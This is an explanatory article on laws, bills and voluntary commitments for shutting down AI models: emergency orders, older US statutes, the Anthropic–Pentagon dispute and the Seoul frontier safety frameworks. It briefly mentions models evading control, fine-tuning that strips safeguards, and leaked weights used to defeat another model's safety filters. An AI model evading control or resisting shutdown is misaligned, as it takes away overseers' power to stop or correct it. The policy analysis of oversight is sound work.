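# Legal Requirements and Government Powers to Shut Down an AI Model

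## What it means to shut down an AI model by law

A legal shutdown of an AI model happens when a statute, government body or court requires someone to stop building the model, running it or offering it to others. Other industries have had emergency shutdowns for decades. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early paper on how developers could pull back a model already in use, gives nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts as examples.

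The law on shutting down AI models is recent and mostly unfinished. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect took both models offline worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Six weeks later members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create an express power to suspend a model, but neither is law. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for wanting kill switches when it is still unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Explaining what a kill switch would shut off requires some technical background, because a model is not a single machine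 in one place.

### Weights, training and copies

An AI model is distinguished from other models by its weights, a very large file of numbers. The developer produces the weights through training, which involves feeding the model a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes months and a great deal of hardware. Inference takes far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do it.

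Each law sets its own definition of a "frontier" model. The definition can be based on technical inputs, measured capabilities or how a developer deploys the model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The two House bills both start with technical inputs but use different ones. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu, uses computing power that would cost over $100 million at market prices and adds a revenue test for the company.

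Heron is an imaginary frontier model. Its developer runs it on its own servers and sells access over the internet. A cloud company holds a second copy of the weights under contract and sells access to its own customers. In both places Heron is a hosted model, because every request passes through a computer that the developer or the cloud company controls, and either of them can refuse it. Last spring the developer also published the weights, so Heron is an open-weight model too, and thousands of people have downloaded it. The developer is now training a successor, Heron 2.

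Developers have less control over downloaded copies of a model than over hosted ones. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer revoke access to them or moderate how people use them. Users run the model on their own machines or on rented cloud servers. A site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but people who already have it can still share it. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that can remove the file. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more effective against them than against a small model that fits on a laptop.

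People who download Heron also modify it. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), quantize it (store the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), prune it, or merge it with another model. All of this costs much less than training from scratch, and fine-tuning can remove the developer's safeguards. A shutdown law has to specify whether these derivatives count as Heron. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated even an unmodified copy as a derivative. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would by default also cover any model made by modifying the named model's weights and any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs.

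### Five ways of stopping, and what each leaves running

Shutting down an AI model can mean at least five different acts. Suppose a government orders only Heron's developer to carry out each act, and the developer does exactly what each order says.

| Order to the developer | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not release Heron 2 | Heron 2 reaching customers | The developer's own use of Heron 2; Heron everywhere |
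| Suspend access to Heron | Requests from the developer's outside users | The developer's own use of Heron; the partner's service; downloaded copies |
| Stop inference of Heron | All outputs from the developer's servers | Training of Heron 2; the partner's service; downloaded copies |
| Stop training | Work on Heron 2 | Heron in all three places |
| Delete Heron's weights | Any restart from the developer's copies | The partner's copy; downloaded copies |

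The developer's own use is easy to overlook. Its engineers may run Heron as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, such as writing code or operating other software. An agent needs no customer account, so if it goes wrong, closing every customer's account won't stop it. This is presumably why the AI Kill Switch Act lists ending user access and stopping inference separately among the things a company must be able to do. The FRONTIER Act goes further and makes internal use a separate category from development and deployment. It has to, because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A ban only on deploying Heron 2 would let both staff and outside testers keep using it.

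Training and inference can also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the better ones. Heron 2 is therefore doing inference while it is still in training. Whether an order to stop "inference" of Heron 2 would halt that training depends on how literally a court read the word. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention training among the actions it lists. The last action on its list is to "shut down" the technology, which the bill does not define, whereas SB 1047's "full shutdown" expressly covered both training and operation.

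Deletion differs from the other four measures because nobody can reverse it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams classify it under decommissioning, which they distinguish from pulling a model off the market, cutting power to the servers, and barring redeployment until an independent review approves it. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and operating records. This would help investigators find out what happened, but the weights could still be used to run the dangerous model after the shutdown, so somebody would have to guard them.

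Some measures are milder than all five. O'Brien, Ee and Williams list blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts, shortening the amount of text a model can take in at once, filtering its outputs and cutting it off from other software. In one of their scenarios, a company finds that people are using its model to run a destabilisation campaign, so it brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. Those customers are exempt because a sudden stop can also do harm. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, so few businesses had come to depend on either. A hospital or power company that has built Heron into its daily work does depend on it, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams expect companies to grow more reluctant to withdraw a model as more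 customers come to rely on it in this way.

Whether an order reaches the other two places where Heron runs depends largely on whom it binds. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them in the suspended activity. The cloud partner, which serves Heron under contract, would probably be bound once it has notice of the order. SB 1047 would have regulated the owners of the hardware directly. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model.

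A stranger who downloaded Heron last spring and runs it alone is not acting together with anyone. On a natural reading, the rule about derivatives does not change this, because it extends the order to more models but not to more people. The stranger could therefore release a fine-tuned Heron under a new name, even though the developer could not.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe a scenario that shows how awkward shutting down a model can become. Someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and users of the leaked copy develop attacks that defeat the safety filters on a second company's hosted model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The second company withdraws its own model, but the leaked model used to develop the attacks stays in circulation.

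### Four things people call a kill switch

The phrase "kill switch" has several meanings. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) applies it to two technical controls. One is a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The other is a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that would not run without a valid licence. In legal discussion, the phrase refers to four other things, and a country can have any one of them without the rest.

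A shutdown-capability requirement obliges a developer to be able to shut down its model. The developer of Heron, for example, would have to build and maintain the means of halting inference and closing accounts, even if they were never used. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose such a requirement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) points out that the company itself would carry out any order, and that officials would get no access to its servers.

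Companies also promise not to deploy a model that turns out too dangerous. The developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, and unless a law attaches a penalty, breaking the promise damages only its reputation. A statute can make such promises binding. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally, and to follow it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Representative Lori Trahan's office gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. Because Heron has already been released, a promise about release can only help with Heron 2.

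A regulator's power to withdraw a product works more slowly and usually involves a closer look at the facts. Officials gather information, hear the company, and then require it to fix the product, restrict it or take it off the market, much as they would with a faulty car or medicine. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office has had a power of this sort over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev. It can request measures that include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market. Because the power is limited to that market, Heron could be withdrawn from sale in Paris while the same weights were still used to answer requests from Texas.

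A company that receives an emergency order has to stop at once and can argue against the order only afterwards. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while officials considered the petition.

If a law lets the government order an emergency shutdown but does not require developers to maintain a shutdown capability, the government may order a stop that the developer has never prepared for and cannot carry out cleanly. The FRONTIER Act, for example, contains no express duty to maintain this capability. A law that requires the capability but grants no emergency power leaves the company to decide whether to use it.

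### Six questions for any shutdown law

Laws, bills and promises of these kinds can be compared by what triggers them, who decides, what must stop, how fast, who reviews the decision and when it ends. The FRONTIER Act is a useful example because its section on emergency orders covers all six points. It is still a bill, which the House referred to committee on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

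The trigger for an order under the FRONTIER Act is an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. It need not have happened yet, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident" that has already occurred. If a laboratory test showed that Heron could give real help to somebody building a biological weapon, and the government thought an attempt was close, the FRONTIER Act could support an order, but that finding alone would not be enough under the AI Kill Switch Act.

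Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to issue an order. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The order could stop all or part of the model's development, deployment or internal use, and it could be limited to particular users, purposes or channels of access. For example, the Secretary could suspend Heron's use as an agent while still allowing ordinary chat.

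The order takes effect when the developer receives it, but it must include a timeline for compliance, which could give the developer hours or weeks. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must offer the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) argues that current proposals focus on who should decide to shut a model down and neglect how anyone would enforce a fast stop in practice.

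Review begins inside the department that issued the order. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide and must show adequate evidence for the order. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review the order while it is provisional, a period of up to 45 days. A developer might therefore lose more than six weeks of business before a judge looks at the facts. Supporters of a fast power will think this delay is justified, since a judge who can suspend an order immediately can also undo its purpose. For a company with a single main product, the loss is severe, particularly if the preliminary judgement turns out to be wrong.

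The bill limits how long a mistaken order can last. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a fresh finding about the facts at that time. The Secretary must also lift an order early once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for orders, so under that bill Heron would stay off until the Secretary of Homeland Security lifted the order or a court set it aside.

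## Emergency statutes written before AI, and whether they reach a model

Neither House bill is law, so a US official who wants to stop a model today must look for the power in statutes Congress wrote for other purposes. Lawyers most often name the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), section 606 of the Communications Act and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Officials can also ask a court for an ordinary injunction.

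One case is enough to test all of these. Suppose Heron's developer, a US company, had never published the weights and had no cloud partner, so Heron runs only on the developer's own servers in Ohio. At nine on a Friday night, federal officials conclude that somebody is using Heron to attack the water systems of several American cities. The attacker and the victims are all Americans in the United States. The officials ask the developer to suspend Heron for the weekend. The developer thinks they have misread the evidence and refuses.

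*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, July 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, ranks older statutes by their likely usefulness for AI oversight. It defines oversight as tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models, so the ranking is not a guide to emergency shutdowns. The Defense Production Act comes first, followed by export controls and IEEPA. The survey also lists conditions on federal funding and the FTC's powers as promising, but describes section 606 as unlikely to be used. Its table does not include ordinary injunctions. It states plainly that existing law could not support a complete oversight regime.

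The list needs some updating. The government has since dropped its main use of the Defense Production Act for AI, and it based its June 2026 order against Anthropic on export controls. The Pentagon has also used a procurement statute against Anthropic, after first threatening to use the Defense Production Act.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct private industry for the national defense. To issue an order, the President need only judge it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and does not have to declare an emergency. Bullock and colleagues note that Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defense. It now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so responding to an attack on water systems would qualify.

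It is much less clear that the President could then order a company to stop something. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the compulsory powers in Title I of the Act. One of these, the priority order, puts the government at the front of a supplier's queue. If the Pentagon placed one for Heron, the developer would have to serve the Pentagon first but could then serve everyone else, including the attacker. The government regularly uses priority orders for software and IT services as well as weapons.

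Title I also lets the President compel a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. In the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian producers. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Apart from this, presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, as the former military appeals judge James Baker has documented.

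Allocation is the closest thing in the Act to a stop order. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order may, for example, require a company to stop producing an item or not to use particular facilities. Commerce probably could not use such an order on Friday night to forbid the developer to run Heron on its Ohio servers, because the same regulations limit allocation to cases where priority orders cannot meet a shortage of something the national defense needs. The Act also bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless that material is scarce and essential to defense, and Heron is not scarce. Commerce might say that it needed the servers themselves, perhaps to run defensive software for the water utilities, and this would not be absurd when computing power is in heavy demand. But if the government then left the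 servers idle, a court would have good reason to treat the explanation as a pretext.

Critics of President Biden's AI policy argued in 2024 that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this argument legally dubious, but it was aimed at a reporting rule and is much stronger against a shutdown order. It also fits recent uses of the Act, which sought to increase production. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a June 2026 memo meant to help arms makers coordinate and expand output, and Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) covers a determination in support of more petroleum capacity.

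Biden's reporting rule rested on section 705 of the Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In his 2023 executive order, he told Commerce to collect details of training runs, the security of model weights and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). Commerce said by the end of January 2024 that it was doing so. The government has since rescinded the order, but the statutory power remains. Officials could use it to demand Heron's logs, which might settle the disagreement about the evidence, but the developer could comply and leave Heron running.

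The government could use any of these powers quickly, because the Act requires no hearing before an order. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is not. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

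The Act also depends on short-term renewals. Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and revived it that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defense bill in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026, and Congress renewed it before that date, but only for ten weeks. A draft of the stopgap funding bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs that the signed law extended. Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an extension to 2031. Without a further renewal, the Title I powers end on 11 December. The sections on voluntary agreements between companies and on reviewing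 foreign investment are permanent, but neither would help anyone shut down Heron.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth had ordered in January that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

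Rozenshtein pointed out the next day that the legal answer depended on what exactly Hegseth wanted. If he wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that the weights were the same and only the terms of sale were changing. Anthropic could answer that it offered no such product to anyone, and that Commerce's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favored the government on this point. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, since a retrained model looks like a new product and the company could argue that the government was compelling its speech.

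A shutdown order would avoid the dispute about new products, because the company would not have to make anything. But the government would also lose its best argument, because it could not claim, as Hegseth could, that it was trying to obtain something for the national defense.

When the deadline came, President Trump and Hegseth instead announced on 27 February, on social media, that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth issued a formal determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). He found that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk and that the matter was too urgent to wait. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in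 the department's work. Rozenshtein had already remarked that the government's positions fit together badly, since it was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to compel its product as essential.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and it has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under an older military procurement statute. That statute defines supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting evidence "slim".

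The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge under the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing one company's "relatively contained" financial harm against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Under the 2018 Act a risk can come from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the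 judges as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 Act.

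A designation of this kind would do little on Friday night. Pentagon staff and contractors would have to stop using Heron for defense work, but the attacker is neither and would not be affected.

The majority's reasoning could still affect shutdown law, although the parties did not argue that point. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon could exclude a developer for keeping the ability to suspend its model at any moment, even for responsible reasons, because suspension could disrupt customers' systems. Congress might one day require the same companies to have that ability. No court has taken the reasoning this far, and a statutory duty to maintain a shutdown capability would give the company a strong defense.

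### IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977, is the legal basis for most US economic sanctions. It suits a shutdown much better than the Defense Production Act does, because it mainly lets the President forbid things. Once he declares a national emergency, he can block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can do this by executive order in an evening, and anyone who willfully disobeys faces up to 20 years in prison.

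The emergency has to concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The Heron case doesn't meet this requirement, because the attacker, the victims, the developer and the servers are all American. Government lawyers could point to the foreign customers or shareholders that a frontier developer usually has. A foreign customer's account might justify an order closing that account, but it is hard to see how it would turn a domestic attack into a foreign threat.

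If the attacker were abroad, the President could declare the emergency, but IEEPA's exception for "informational materials" would limit his powers. He could not regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of publications, films, artworks, news feeds and similar material in any medium. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on this exception to block Trump's IEEPA restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. They reasoned that TikTok's users were sharing informational materials across borders and that the government could not avoid the exception by regulating the company that carried them.

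Heron's developer could make a similar argument about the text and images that Heron sends to users abroad. The argument is weaker for the weights, which look more like software than a publication, and weaker still for a model operating somebody's computer. The exception also leaves out material subject to certain export controls, so the government might be able to narrow the exception by first placing the model under those controls.

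In 2024, Bullock and colleagues listed IEEPA as already in use for AI. That January, Commerce had proposed a rule under it requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. The Supreme Court has since struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on IEEPA. The Court was deciding whether a power to regulate imports includes a power to tax them, so the ruling does not directly threaten an order prohibiting a transaction, which the statute's text plainly allows. But it suggests that the justices would closely scrutinize a President who claimed a foreign emergency in order to control a domestic product.

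### Section 606 of the Communications Act

People who talk about a presidential "internet kill switch" usually mean Section 606, which dates from 1934. Subsection (c) lets the President shut down radio stations and some devices that emit electromagnetic radiation after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or "other national emergency". Every computer emits a little of this radiation, so Bullock and colleagues say the power may extend to servers.

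However, the statute's wording weighs against applying it to an AI model. The President may close a device only if it is suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added this language in 1951, when it worried that enemy aircraft would find American cities by homing in on their transmitters. The processors that run a model emit radiation, but aircraft could not navigate by it.

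Subsection (d) covers facilities for wire communication, which arguably include much of the internet. The President can use it only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States, so a general emergency is not enough. A criminal attack by one American is neither a war nor a threat of war. Even with a proclamation, the developer could argue that its data center is a customer of the communications network and not part of it. The President might then close the lines that serve the building, which could cut off other businesses, and the government would owe the owners compensation.

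President Roosevelt used section 606 after Pearl Harbor to control and close radio stations. No president has used it to shut down an internet service, and the 2024 estimate that it is "unlikely to be used" still looks right. The section's only real advantage is speed, since a proclamation takes effect without a hearing.

### The FTC and orders to delete models

The FTC has made companies destroy models. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and since 2019 it has sometimes demanded that a company delete the data involved in a violation and the algorithms built through it.

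Everalbum, a photo-storage company, misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, the weight-loss company WW agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built from data collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, accepted a deletion order and a five-year ban on using such systems in its stores.

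So the FTC's remedies can include deleting a model and stopping its use. All three companies settled, however, so the FTC never had to prove in court that it could impose deletion on a company that refused. The FTC had also investigated for a long time, and no hospital or power company depended on the models.

The FTC has a faster option for Friday night, which is to ask a federal judge to halt a practice while its own case proceeds. It would need a reason to think that the developer was breaking consumer law. If the developer had advertised safeguards against cyberattacks and then quietly switched them off, the FTC could allege deception. Otherwise it would have to argue that running Heron was an unfair practice, meaning that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The people drinking the water couldn't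 avoid the injury, but the developer would argue that Heron benefited its other users and that the attacker had caused the harm. This might be why Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC was more likely to help with tracking AI development than with licensing it.

### Ordinary injunctions

A judge can order almost any measure the government might want, including a halt to inference, and can do so overnight because federal courts have procedures for urgent requests outside office hours. Under the federal rules, a judge may grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. Such an order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. A developer that ignored the order would be in contempt, and a judge could impose daily fines that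 grow until the company obeys.

The evidence of danger might well persuade a judge on Friday night, but the government must also show that it is likely to win a lawsuit against the developer. To win, it needs a developer that is violating somebody's legal rights or breaking a law. Computer-crime statutes mostly punish people who act knowingly or intentionally, so a company that merely sells access to a model that a customer then misuses may not have broken any of them. The company's legal position gets worse once officials have told it about the attack.

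The government could try suing for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public. State attorneys general regularly bring these claims under state law. The federal government could cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a rail strike although no statute specifically authorized the government to seek one. A judge might extend *Debs* for a weekend to protect the water supply, but that would be a very large extension, and the developer could have the case before an appeals court by Monday.

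The government also could not skip the lawsuit by relying on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of cases already properly before them. The FBI tried to use it in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant the power the government sought. Rozenshtein explains that courts were skeptical because the Act only fills procedural gaps and does not itself give the government power to compel a company.

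The government's best chance on Friday night is probably a much smaller order against the attacker, where its case is obvious. A federal injunction also binds anyone who learns of it and continues to act in concert with the defendant. If officials served the developer with the order, it would take a serious legal risk by continuing to answer the attacker's requests, so it would probably close the account. Heron would stay online for everyone else, and if the attacker had a second account under another name, officials would have to find it before it could be closed.

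## The 2024 Seoul commitments not to deploy, and what companies did with them

Older statutes probably would not let the government stop Heron against its developer's wishes, so a lot depends on what developers have promised to do. The most widely adopted promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but they are voluntary and neither government can enforce them.

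Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) from China. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasised that Chinese and Emirati companies had joined American ones. Four more companies signed later, apparently 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. Officials added names to the list on 7 February 2025, according to the update log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the twenty, although both have signed separate Chinese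 commitments.

### What the companies promised

Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, the framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. The company also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models were to crossing a threshold.

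The framework then had to describe what the company would do if a model reached a threshold, including a process for continuing only if the company judged that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

Suppose Heron's developer states in its framework that it would be intolerable for a model to help a biology student make a pathogen that could start a pandemic. Tests during training suggest that Heron 2 could do this. The developer adds filters, but hired testers get past them within a day. The developer has promised not to release Heron 2 or continue developing it if it can't find a safeguard that works.

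The developer chose that threshold itself. Under the commitments, it should have taken input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it is headquartered, but only "as appropriate", and no government has to approve the result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that companies have therefore defined the harms they plan for differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For malicious use, xAI's figure is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion, while one of Anthropic's two frameworks starts at more than fifty deaths or $1 billion. A model that might help somebody kill 500 people could therefore fall within the risks that xAI and Anthropic plan for but outside OpenAI's definition.

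The company also judges whether its mitigations are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, although a committee of the board can overrule the leaders. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without saying which one, and xAI's does not identify a decision-maker. Under the Seoul text, companies commit only to explaining how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all". Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers focus on whether the company followed its procedures, not on whether it reached the right conclusions about risk. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

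It is unclear how much the words "in the extreme" limit the promise. They more naturally describe the point at which every milder measure has failed, so that a company must give up any model whose risks it cannot bring under its own threshold. They might instead confine the promise to the very worst dangers. Even on the first reading, much depends on the word "cannot". If Heron's developer expects to have better filters in three months, it can say that mitigations are possible, so it has not promised to abandon Heron 2. It should still hold back the release until the filters are ready, but that duty is weaker because the company has committed only to set out the "processes they intend to follow".

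The promise not to develop a model is even harder to apply, because developers often make a model safer by training it further, for example to refuse dangerous requests. A company that wanted to continue development could describe much of its remaining training as an attempt at mitigation, sometimes correctly.

The commitments do not expressly require companies to withdraw a model that people are already using. Companies agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", and one can argue that the developer of a hosted model deploys it again every day it answers requests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio seems to have read the promise this way. In the UK government's announcement, he welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models" until they could make them safe. But Heron's developer could reply that it deployed Heron last year and promised only not to deploy dangerous models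 in the future. In the Friday-night case, it would also deny that Heron had crossed any threshold, and the commitments give nobody else the authority to decide. The commitments are also of little use against downloaded copies.

The commitments set no penalty for a breach, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. The FTC might treat a secretly broken promise as deception. But a developer that openly rewrote its framework a week before a release would have a good defense, because the commitments allow frameworks to evolve. More recent instruments, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, give these frameworks more legal weight.

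### Which companies published a framework

Many signatories missed the deadline. Soon after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed eleven published policies, and xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

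NVIDIA later published a framework, so by December 2025 METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories with published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), updated that month, also recorded which of the twelve state conditions for halting deployment or development.

| Signatories | Published a framework | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
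|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Naver, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic, NVIDIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | – | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No | – | – |

In total, nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments cover both, but at the end of 2025 only six of the twenty signatories had included both in their frameworks.

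*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score only 54%, three times the median score. Evidence about what companies do in practice comes largely from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) examined five of the published frameworks and rated two as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. It rated one as still in progress and could not tell how much of the other two had been implemented.

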